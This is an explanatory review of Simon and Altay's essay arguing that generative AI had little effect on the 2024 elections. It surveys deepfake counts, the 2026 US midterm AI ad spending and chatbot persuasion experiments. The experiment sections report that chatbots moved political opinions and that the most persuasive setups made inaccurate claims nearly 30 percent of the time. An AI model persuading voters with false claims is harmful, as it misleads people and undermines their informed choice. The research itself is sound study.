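# "Don't Panic (Yet)": Simon and Altay's review of generative AI in the 2024 elections

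## The forecasts about AI and the 2024 elections, and the essay that answered them

*Don't Panic (Yet)* is an essay on generative AI and elections by Felix M. Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, and Sacha Altay, a behavioral scientist at the University of Zurich. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in July 2025. Simon and Altay conclude that generative AI played no significant role in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. They also think outsized effects are unlikely in the coming years.

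Generative AI means AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. The term became common after the US company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they didn't say or do. A cheap fake is misleading material made without AI, such as a real photograph with a false caption or a slowed-down video. Cheap fakes appeared in campaigns long before ChatGPT, so anyone who predicts that AI will change elections is claiming that it adds something to what cheap fakes could already do.

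### The forecasts

Simon and Altay open with three quoted warnings. The most dramatic, "tech-enabled Armageddon", comes from Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. VOA, the US international broadcaster, reported her speech in September 2023. Ressa was describing the present, though Simon and Altay present the phrase as a prediction about where generative AI would take the world. She blamed technology platforms that compete for people's attention, and thought generative AI was making an existing crisis worse. She did predict that by the end of 2024 the world would know whether democracy "lives or dies", but she didn't say how to tell which had happened.

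The second phrase, "elections get screwed up", is from an April 2024 Washington Post article by Verma and Zakrzewski about deepfakes in India's general election. In the version carried by the Sun Journal, an Indian deepfake maker named Jadoun said he turned down jobs meant to defame or deceive, but expected plenty of other consultants to accept them. Experts were seeing more political deepfakes around the world, though nobody knew how many existed. This was good evidence that the trade was growing, but much weaker evidence about its effect on elections. The phrase itself doesn't specify a country or a kind of damage.

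The third forecast came from Hillary Clinton. "Anybody who's not worried is not paying attention," she told a meeting of experts, according to Aspen Digital's *A.I. Election Threat is Significant* (2024), subtitled "Not Insurmountable". She added that people were already planning to distort elections in the United States and elsewhere. Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, expected AI-aided campaigns aimed at keeping local blocs of voters at home, manipulation of voters who do not speak English, and decoy news sites. It did not estimate the size or likelihood of any of these.

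Simon and Altay also cite the World Economic Forum, whose Global Risks Reports of 2024 and 2025 both listed misinformation and adverse outcomes of AI among the potentially severe risks of the next two years. According to a summary of the 2024 edition by ORF, an Indian think tank, misinformation and disinformation of every kind ranked first for severity over two years. AI-generated misinformation and disinformation ranked second among the risks most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2024. These rankings show which risks respondents feared more than others but give no probabilities, so even a highly ranked risk could be unlikely.

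Others made stronger predictions than anyone the essay quotes in its opening. An opinion piece in Newsweek declared that deepfakes would change the outcomes of many democratic elections across the globe in 2024. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change voters' preferences, as Tech Policy Press later recalled.

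Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more careful prediction in August 2024. In their written debate, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, Farid and McIsaac (2024) agreed that AI-generated misinformation would affect the US vote but disagreed about how much. Farid said the effect was definite but its size was unknown. His main reason was that tens of thousands of votes in a few battleground states had separated the candidates in the last two presidential elections, so misinformation could matter without moving millions of people. This is a serious argument, because an effect too small for any national poll to detect could still decide a close state. He also said that AI was only part of the problem, and pointed to cheap fakes of President Biden made only by cropping and trimming.

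Chris McIsaac, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, expected AI to have a minor effect. He noted that 60 percent of states had finished their primaries without any meaningful disruption from AI. Farid replied that the harm had come as "a million cuts" to public trust instead of one major event. This version of the prediction is very hard to test. Trust in American institutions had been falling for decades, and Farid's examples, including the Capitol riot of January 2021 and the belief that vaccines contained microchips, predate ChatGPT.

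Some forecasts were moderate from the start. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, published *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* in 2023, a year before the US vote. The group expected AI to amplify existing threats and thought it unlikely to introduce new kinds. It cited a Twitter user in Kentucky who had claimed to have shredded a box of Republican ballots. The post had no picture and little effect, and the group asked whether a convincing synthetic image would have given it more. Protect Democracy worried less about a single fake released in the last days of a campaign than about familiar methods used at larger scale, including robocalls in a cloned voice and floods of records requests to election offices. About two months after the report appeared, robocalls in New Hampshire used an imitation of Biden's voice.

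Roberta Braga, who directs a research institute on digital democracy, told Fortune (2023) that she feared the same false stories would be recycled with more sophisticated tactics. Cristian Vaccari, a scholar of political communication, thought it "unlikely, albeit not impossible" that malicious use of AI would sway an upcoming election. He told Dazed that campaign effects tend to be negligible unless a race is very close, which is the exception Farid based his case on.

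| Forecast | Event | Size | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ressa, in VOA | Democracy "lives or dies" | None | End of 2024 | None |
| Phrase from Verma and Zakrzewski | Elections "get screwed up" | None | None | None |
| Clinton, in Aspen Digital | Attempts to distort elections | None | 2024 | None |
| World Economic Forum, in ORF | Material crisis from AI-generated misinformation | Global scale | 2024 | Ranked second, no figure |
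| Newsweek | Deepfakes change election outcomes | "Many cases" | 2024 | Certain |
| Jourová, in Tech Policy Press | Deepfakes shift voters' preferences | "Atomic bomb" | None | "Could" |
| Farid | AI misinformation affects the US election | Unknown | November 2024 | Certain |
| McIsaac | AI misinformation affects the US election | Minor | November 2024 | Certain |
| Protect Democracy | AI amplifies old threats | None | 2024 cycle | New kinds of threat "unlikely" |
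| Braga, in Fortune | Old stories, better tactics | None | 2024 | None |
| Vaccari, in Dazed | Malicious AI use sways an election | Small unless the race is close | None | "Unlikely" |

Nobody in this group gave a numerical probability, and the Newsweek piece is the only alarming forecast that a record of results could refute. This limits how well Simon and Altay can rebut the warnings they quote. They can show that AI did little in 2024, but that does not prove Clinton wrong, because she predicted nothing measurable.

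The surveys that Simon and Altay cite only partly show whether the grand predictions were widely shared or came from a few quotable people. In a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 86 percent expressed significant or extreme concern that AI could help false information spread, and 79 percent said the same about its use to manipulate public opinion on a large scale. In a survey of eight countries by Ejaz and colleagues, including Brazil, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, 84 percent of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. All three figures measure concern, and a researcher can be extremely concerned about an outcome she considers unlikely.

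Two American polls that McIsaac cites come closer to forecasts. In an October 2023 poll by the Associated Press, nearly 60 percent of Americans expected AI to increase the spread of election misinformation. In an April 2024 survey by Elon University, more than three-quarters expected deceptive uses of AI to affect the outcome of the presidential election. So the belief that Simon and Altay set out to answer was common, at least in the United States. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* found nearly 30,000 news articles in one year on how generative AI might affect coming elections, but judged that the technology had so far changed the information landscape less than people had first expected.

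### From the 2023 commentary to the 2025 essay

Simon and Altay had taken their position before most of these elections. In October 2023, they and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier published *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. It sorted the fears about generative AI into a table of four arguments: AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, personalize it, and lead well-meaning users to produce plausible falsehoods by accident.

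They answered the first three. They argued that more misinformation would not attract more readers, because the internet already held plenty that nobody looked at, and a small group of very active users consumed most of what did get seen. Better misinformation would still not reach most people, who rely on a handful of mainstream outlets. By their rough calculation, misleading content is so rare compared with reliable content that AI would have to raise its appeal 20 to 100 times more than it raised the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. On personalization, they argued that AI made a tailored message cheaper to write but didn't change the cost of getting it to the right person.

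The calculation concerns average consumption, so it doesn't cover a single fake released just before a vote. The three authors acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. Their own forecast was vague by the standard of the table above, since they expected "at best modest effects" on misinformation in general and made no prediction about any particular election.

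The next version appeared in MIT Technology Review in September 2024, after many of the year's elections but two months before the American one. In *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*, Simon, McBride and Altay (2024) asked how accurate the early warnings had been and gave the provisional answer "not very". The article's opening already included all three quotations about Armageddon, screwed-up elections and not paying attention. In their acknowledgments, Simon and Altay say the 2025 essay grew out of this article after the Knight Institute invited them to join its project on AI and democratic freedoms. They then restated the case for a wider audience in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, and discussed the harms of exaggerated alarm in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* on the Oxford Internet Institute's blog.

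Between 2023 and 2025 the four arguments became six. The first three stayed, though Simon and Altay widened them from misinformation to information of any kind. In 2023 they had set aside the fourth, about accidental falsehoods, as too dependent on the version of each tool. By 2025 Google, Microsoft and Meta had built generative AI into search engines and social media, and the old fourth argument had grown into one about how voters get their information. The liar's dividend, the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing genuine evidence as an AI fake, had been a point under quality and moved to a new heading about doubt. Relationships between people and chatbots had appeared only in a 2023 footnote, which called the idea "entirely speculative". They now became the sixth argument. The full list runs:

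1. Quantity: AI makes content cheap to produce at scale, so misinformation reaches more people and crowds out other information.
2. Quality: AI makes convincing content cheap, so voters are easier to persuade or deceive.
3. Personalization: AI fits messages to each person's tastes and preferences, which makes them more persuasive.
4. New modes of information consumption: voters who ask chatbots about an election get wrong, poor or biased answers, and authoritative sources lose ground.
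5. Destabilization of reality: realistic fakes make people doubt accurate information and give politicians the liar's dividend.
6. Human-AI relationships: people form lasting bonds with AI systems, which can then mislead or manipulate them.

Simon and Altay do not present the list of six as complete, and it omits an important risk, AI-aided attacks on the running of elections. These include cyberattacks on voting infrastructure and the harassment or overloading of election officials. Protect Democracy had counted such attacks among the ways AI could do the most damage, and a reader could accept every answer in the essay and still worry about them.

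The essay focuses on national elections in broadly democratic countries, which Simon and Altay define as those where people choose their rulers in competitive elections. They mostly leave out autocracies, reasoning that rulers there have largely settled the result in advance, but they call for research on how AI might strengthen the censorship and surveillance those rulers already use. Their main claim also excludes local races, where Brookings had warned that fakes would be harder to detect because fewer people are watching.

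Simon and Altay assess only the harmful effects of AI in those countries, not uses that might inform voters or improve debate. They do not argue that benefits will cancel out harms, because they consider the benefits speculative too. They do not quantify "outsized". They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

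## What was counted in the elections of 2023 to 2026

Simon and Altay's verdict on the 2024 elections relies mostly on other people's counts. Garimella and Chauchard examined viral WhatsApp messages in India. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for AI research, looked for viral AI fakes during the British, French and EU elections. Rahman and colleagues studied what fact-checkers in Bangladesh published, and the News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, recorded misinformation about the US election. Meta and the fact-checking organization Logically Facts reported on their own work.

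| Election | Counted by | Sample | AI items | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than 24 | About 1% |
| UK | Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI-enabled disinformation and deepfakes | 16 | No total given |
| EU and France | Alan Turing Institute | The same | 11 combined | No total given |
| Bangladesh | Rahman and colleagues | Items examined by professional fact-checkers | No number given | 1.9% |
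| US | News Literacy Project | Recorded examples of election misinformation | No number given | About 6% |
| Worldwide | Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms | No number given | Under 1% |
| Worldwide | Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | About 23 | 1.35% |

Most of the remaining misleading material took familiar forms. In Bangladesh it was largely fake quotes and picture cards, and in the United States the most common trick was to take a real image or quotation out of context. The Turing Institute found no evidence that AI fakes had meaningfully affected the British or European results, but it did find people using AI to incite hatred against politicians.

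Simon and Altay also cite two American sources that did not depend on fact-checkers. Brennen and colleagues examined Meta's and Google's public archives of political ads and found no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the general election. The US intelligence agencies, which can see some covert activity that fact-checkers can't, said in September 2024 that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but not revolutionizing them.

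### What the shares measure

None of these figures measures AI's share of everything voters saw. Fact-checkers choose what to examine, and they have good reasons to prefer prominent claims that they can settle with evidence. When Meta reports that AI made up less than one percent of fact-checked misinformation, that figure covers only what fact-checkers chose and had time to check. The Indian count has a better denominator, because Garimella and Chauchard started from messages that had gone viral. Their one percent is a share of those messages, so it can't be compared directly with the News Literacy Project's six percent, which is a share of known misinformation.

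AI-written text is harder to identify. A fact-checker can often show that a photograph or recording is synthetic, for instance by finding the original, but a false sentence can read the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The counts therefore mostly measure AI-made pictures, sound and video, and AI-written posts could be many times more common than the table suggests. Simon and Altay also note that it is hard to distinguish AI-generated content from human work that AI has merely touched up.

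Most of these counts give every item the same weight, regardless of how many people saw it. Suppose fact-checkers examine 100 false posts, and the only AI fake among them gets a million views while the other 99 get 5,000 each. The AI fake is one percent of the items but gets about 67 percent of the views. The Indian and Turing Institute counts partly avoid this problem because they include only material that spread widely, though viral items can still differ enormously in reach.

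Still, the counts refute the popular prediction that convincing fakes would flood the 2024 elections. People looked for them in several countries and found only a handful. For the prediction to have been right, all the counts would have to be far too low, which is plausible for text but much less so for video of politicians.

The technology magazine WIRED collected known uses of AI in the 2024 elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analyzed all 78 cases and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. The most common non-deceptive use was campaigning. In 19 of the 22 campaigning cases, candidates or supporters apparently wanted only to improve their material. One Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to read out messages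 he had typed. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the other 35 were political communication.

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI by hiring Photoshop experts, video editors or voice actors. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. For example, a voice impersonator could have recorded the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. One video in the collection featured a hired stage actor and used no AI.

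This argument is convincing for a single fake, but less so for someone who wants a thousand, or who wants one within the hour and doesn't know a voice actor. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the familiar point that AI doesn't make distribution any cheaper. They also acknowledge that their collection may be missing many entries. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which started in September 2023, had 133 entries. A list of AI uses has no denominator, so we can learn from it what people did with AI but not how common it was.

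### Would a large effect have shown?

Simon and Altay accept that the field needs much better data, but they argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, "it would have left clearer traces", such as results that differed from the polls or anomalies in measures of voter engagement.

Comparing election results with final polls can reveal a large swing in the last days of a campaign, after pollsters have finished their interviews. It can't reveal slower persuasion. If AI content had moved three percent of voters over the summer, the final polls would have already reflected the change and matched the result. The comparison can't detect small effects either, because final polls are often off by a couple of points for ordinary reasons, such as who agrees to answer. A shift of half a point would be indistinguishable from that error, and so would the kind of small shift in a close state that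 worried Farid.

Simon and Altay's second and better reason for ruling out "strong" effects is that campaigns and propagandists did not commonly use AI for political persuasion in 2024. But the evidence for low use comes largely from the same counts, which can miss AI-generated text. The data support about as much as Simon and Altay conclude, since they leave room for subtler effects, provided that "strong" means shifts of several percentage points.

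The best-known example of a possible late swing is Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip went viral that seemed to show the leading pro-European candidate was involved in electoral fraud. His party lost to that of Robert Fico, who favored closer relations with Russia. The argument that the clip mattered rests mostly on its timing. It appeared during the 48 hours before the vote when Slovak politicians and media are supposed to stop campaigning, so there was little chance to rebut it. It also concerned the honesty of the election.

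Nadal and Jančárik, whom Simon and Altay quote, call the idea of an election swung by a deepfake "reductive". They point to public demand for Fico's message, and Simon and Altay add deep social divisions, distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia. These factors explain how Fico could win without any help from AI, but they don't rule out that the clip also moved some votes. The margin is stronger evidence against a decisive effect. Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead, so to account for the gap, the clip would have had to make one voter in forty switch directly from one party to the other. That seems unlikely for a single recording in two days, but no one has measured its effect.

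### Political AI that doesn't try to deceive

A more basic objection is that the people counting were looking for the wrong thing. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) is an interview study by Daepp and colleagues in Taiwan and India, which both have a great deal of online propaganda. In Taiwan they interviewed people who defend against it, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed people who make it, including influencers and political consultants. They found that deception was neither the main reason people used AI nor the main way it had an effect. Indian creators wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risks. Taiwanese defenders worried less about any single falsehood than about efforts to make certain narratives look more widespread than they were.

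Neither practice would show up properly in the table above. Fact-checkers have no reason to examine an obvious cartoon. They also would not flag a thousand reworded posts that each express an opinion, although together the posts might give a false impression of what the public thinks. Daepp and colleagues argue that the word "deepfake" has led defenders to prepare for one kind of misuse and neglect others.

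Indonesia's 2024 election had two examples of what researchers call softfakes, AI-made imagery meant to create a mood or flatter a candidate, often openly artificial. NPR (2024) reported that the party Golkar used AI to recreate Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, in a video endorsing its candidates, which its deputy chairman posted on X. Viewers did not need to believe Suharto was alive for the video to work. His former son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, won the presidency with Golkar's support. Prabowo is a former general whom many people accuse of human rights abuses, and his campaign used AI-made cartoon avatars to make him look likable.

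Simon and Altay discuss softfakes, including the memes that both leading candidates produced in Argentina in 2023. They argue that cartoons and posters have always done the same job and that AI only makes it more efficient. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI has created a new kind of propaganda, but it doesn't address the point about measurement, since low counts of deceptive fakes are little evidence of how much softfakes affected anyone. The interviews by Daepp and colleagues can't measure that effect either. They can establish what creators are trying to do, but not whether it works, and creators have an interest in believing that it does.

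### The midterms of 2026

Most American campaign teams in 2024 used AI only for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails and social media posts, according to a report by the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs that Simon and Altay cite. Three presidential campaigns, however, offered voters a chatbot avatar of their candidate. The Social Science Research Council noted that campaigns might not remain so restrained in 2026.

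The best running count of spending on AI-generated political ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its staff follow news reports, search for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and watch for AI visuals. They add up what sponsors spent on showing each ad, using estimates from the tracking company AdImpact. The project published its first count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported the mid-October total in the trade press, in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. The highest figure appeared after the vote in Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item for Nieman Lab that credits the journalism institute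 Poynter.

| Date in 2026 | AI ads identified | Spending on them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | At least $19.7 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| September 4 | At least 164 | Just under $80 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| October 16 | 220 | At least $137 million | Greenwood |
| November 12 | Not given | $187 million | Deck |

Deck does not name the tracker behind the $187 million, but he puts the figure at more than 3,000 times the spending of the 2024 cycle. That fits the Wesleyan estimate of $50,000 for 2024, reported in the Washington Post story *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026). The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure is so small. The Wesleyan project also described its AI count as new in May 2026, so it may have missed more spending in 2024.

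The Wesleyan researchers call their totals an undercount because it is often impossible to tell whether an ad used AI. No federal rule requires a label. PolitiFact reported that sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections by the 2024 vote, many of which required disclaimers on synthetic media shown close to an election. Even so, 69 percent of the ads on the September list had no disclaimer. However, the totals also include ads that AI only enhanced, and the spending total includes the full cost of showing such an ad even if AI supplied only one image.

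In May, known AI ads accounted for only about one percent of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on congressional and governors' races. Total political ad spending reached almost $3 billion by August 9, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so the September figure for AI ads was below three percent of the total. Undetected AI ads would raise that share, but there would have to be very many of them to make it large.

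Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80 percent of the ads on the September list, and Democratic ones sponsored 11 percent. Republicans accounted for 83 percent of the spending and Democrats for 14 percent. Deck later put the share of ads from Republican-affiliated groups at 90 percent.

In March, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an ad in the Texas Senate race in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, read out posts from X. PolitiFact explained that the posts were real but the footage was not. The ad is hard to classify as either deceptive or honest, because Talarico wrote the words but never spoke them on camera. In June the state's governor, Greg Abbott, posted an image of what appeared to be a female version of Talarico, which Google's AI tool Gemini identified as mostly or entirely made with Google AI. The Wesleyan totals cover paid advertising,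 so they wouldn't include a politician's ordinary post like this one.

Talarico made the ads a campaign issue. In one of his own ads, he walked among television sets showing Republican attacks on him, denied their claims about his views, and said that the truth about his opponent Ken Paxton was "bad enough" without AI. Shuham reported that another was labeled "Made by humans, not AI".

In the NPR report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) called Talarico, who won, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. The headline is much firmer than the election results justify. There is no poll or experiment in the headline or the summary beneath it. The summary gives Republican strategists' view that campaigns are still learning how to use AI after heavy losses up and down the ballot. The strategists know what they tried,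 but they can't observe how the same voters would have behaved without the ads.

The election results don't show whether the AI ads worked either. Talarico won, but without the ads he might have won by more, or by less because he would have had less to campaign against. Much else was happening in Texas, where advertisers spent more than $112 million on the race in under three weeks of September, with 82.5 percent of it coming from outside groups, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Nationally, Republicans used AI most, but they were also the party of an unpopular president in a year when voters worried about the cost of living, so they could have lost badly even if their AI ads had worked quite well.

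In October, 43 percent of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty 2026, *Scripps News poll*). This is a poor measure even of deception, because people who are still fooled can't report it. It also doesn't measure whether the ads changed votes, because someone can believe a false ad about a candidate they already disliked.

A proper test would show the ads in some randomly chosen areas, withhold them in others, and compare the votes. Without one, the midterms show only that the use of AI rose enormously in two years and that the side relying on it gained no advantage large enough to see. Simon and Altay's forecast still holds, since they predicted small effects and did not predict that use would stay low. But low use was one of their two reasons for thinking that AI had done little in 2024, and that reason is now weaker. AI ads were still only a small part of what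 voters saw in 2026, so they could have had a large effect only if they persuaded people far better than ordinary ads do.

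## Why the essay expected few votes to change, and what chatbot experiments found

Simon and Altay doubt that AI will make political messages much more persuasive. A message changes a vote only if someone makes it, a platform or a person delivers it, and a voter notices it, believes it and acts on it at the election. Generative AI makes the first of these five steps much cheaper, but Simon and Altay think it does little for the other four.

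Suppose a campaign spends $1,000 making an ad and $50,000 showing it to a million people. A fifth of them notice it, 2 percent of those change their minds, and half of those vote accordingly, which gains the campaign 2,000 votes. If AI makes the ad for free and the campaign spends the saved $1,000 on showing it, the ad reaches 20,000 more people and gains 40 more votes. If AI instead made people who notice the ad twice as likely to change their minds, the campaign would gain another 2,000.

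### Quantity, quality and personalization

Simon and Altay expect a greater quantity of misinformation to have little effect, even if people used AI only to produce it, because attention is finite and the people who consume misinformation mostly go looking for it. People who dislike vaccines, for example, are much more likely to visit vaccine-skeptical websites. Extra supply would matter only if some of that demand were unmet, and Simon and Altay had already doubted in 2023 that it was. They allow an exception for "data voids", subjects on which a search turns up very little. Their argument is also weaker against the fake consensus that worried Taiwan's fact-checkers and officials, because its effect doesn't depend on anyone searching for it.

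Simon and Altay accept that AI's gains in quality probably help liars more than newsrooms, since a newsroom that fakes its material risks losing its audience. But crude fakes are already good enough for people who like the story. The source also matters more than realism, so a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary user. They add that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy. It can imitate a trusted source, though, as the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire did. Their argument therefore works better for an anonymous clip on social media than for a phone call, where the listener has little besides the voice to judge by.

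Personalization extends microtargeting, the older practice of using personal data to send different political messages to narrowly defined groups or individuals. AI could write a separate message for every voter, but the campaign would still face the delivery costs that the 2023 commentary had pointed out. It would also need accurate data about each person, and it would have to want to tailor its messages. Simon and Altay cite research showing that most spending on targeted political ads uses a single criterion, such as gender, and that American party strategists often override their data models with gut feeling. They also cite an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were not measurably more persuasive than its untailored ones. Of these obstacles, campaign habits are the least likely to last, given how quickly spending on AI ads grew before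 the 2026 midterms.

### Field experiments on campaigns

Simon and Altay base their claim that voters are hard to persuade mainly on experiments in real campaigns. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and added nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

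Simon and Altay do not mention the exceptions that Kalla and Broockman found. Campaigns did persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. Contacting voters long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. The average effect of zero is therefore good evidence about a typical general election, but not about every election or ballot measure.

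Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads' effect on turnout differed slightly between kinds of voters. This is strong evidence against the idea that people eventually give in to repeated ads, but the study measured turnout, so it can't show how many people switched candidates.

Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or how favorably people saw the candidates. But they removed both sides' ads, and if the two sides' ads had moved a few voters in opposite directions, removing them all would have left the average unchanged. The result is therefore reassuring about political advertising as a whole, but less so about cases where one campaign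 has a much better tool than its opponent.

### The chatbot experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. They released the paper in July 2025, the month the essay appeared, and the journal *Science* published it in December. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They then compared the average rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

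The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among those who started out opposed. These are average movements along a scale. Someone who goes from 20 to 36 still disagrees, so a ten-point effect does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

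Some of the findings support Simon and Altay. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.34 points to 10.60. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots' persuasiveness on candidates as well as policies, in experiments published in Nature the same month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favored candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than the average political ad achieves. People who had opposed the candidate moved more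 than existing supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Kalla and Broockman likewise found that people are easier to persuade on ballot measures, when they have no party to follow.

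Both teams found that supplying facts was among the most effective strategies, but that some of the claims presented as facts were wrong. In the study by Lin and colleagues, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

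The errors seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. However, the false claims did not make the chatbots less persuasive either. Simon and Altay had suggested that language models may persuade better when the evidence is on their side, though they left the question open and noted that a model can cherry-pick facts. These results suggest that any such advantage offers little protection against false claims.

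Simon and Altay also wrote that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. They cited Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), whose *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign ads. Within a year, that result no longer held. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models on 19,145 people. In its August 2025 experiment, chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But the chatbots also had more of each person's time, since the video lasted no more than a minute and a typical conversation ran to seven turns.

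AI was also more persuasive than expert humans who had the same opportunity to talk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points, and it beat the canvassers by 5.9.

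The debaters averaged 54 words per message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. So its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply, which helps only if people are willing to read it.

| Experiments | What participants rated | Immediate effect | What remained |
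|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK policies, 0–100 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, in Vargiu and Nai | US presidential candidates, 0–100 | 2–3 points | About a third after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Support for in-state tuition | About 13 percentage points | About 5 percentage points after five weeks |
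| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK policies, 0–100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

A conversation in early October could therefore still have some effect on election day, but one in January would have very little.

These experiments mainly weaken Simon and Altay's claims about belief. People who spend several minutes with a good chatbot do change their views, including people who start out opposed, and part of the change lasts for weeks. The experiments strengthen the claim that personalization adds little. They barely test the claims about delivery and attention, because the researchers arranged both, and they don't show how many people would vote differently. Even the study of Harris and Trump measured support on a scale, not votes. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers, so its effects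 can extend to behavior. But the donations came out of a £1 bonus, and the effect was undetectable about four and a half months later.

Simon made a similar point about attention in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, an article in the online publication Transformer. He was responding to the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Simon accepted that chatbots are persuasive but noted that the researchers had paid participants to talk to the chatbots, so it was unclear whether people would engage with them the same way outside an experiment. He also expected people to avoid or discount chatbots they disagree with, as they already do with politicians and news media.

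This is a good objection to predicting election results from the experiments, but it doesn't explain the changes of opinion, because the control groups were also taking part in paid surveys and their views did not move as much. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that participants could leave after two turns without losing any pay, yet stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. But they agree with Simon that the main limit is the difficulty of getting people to hold long political conversations voluntarily, which they call a "critical bottleneck".

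### What it costs to find people who will talk

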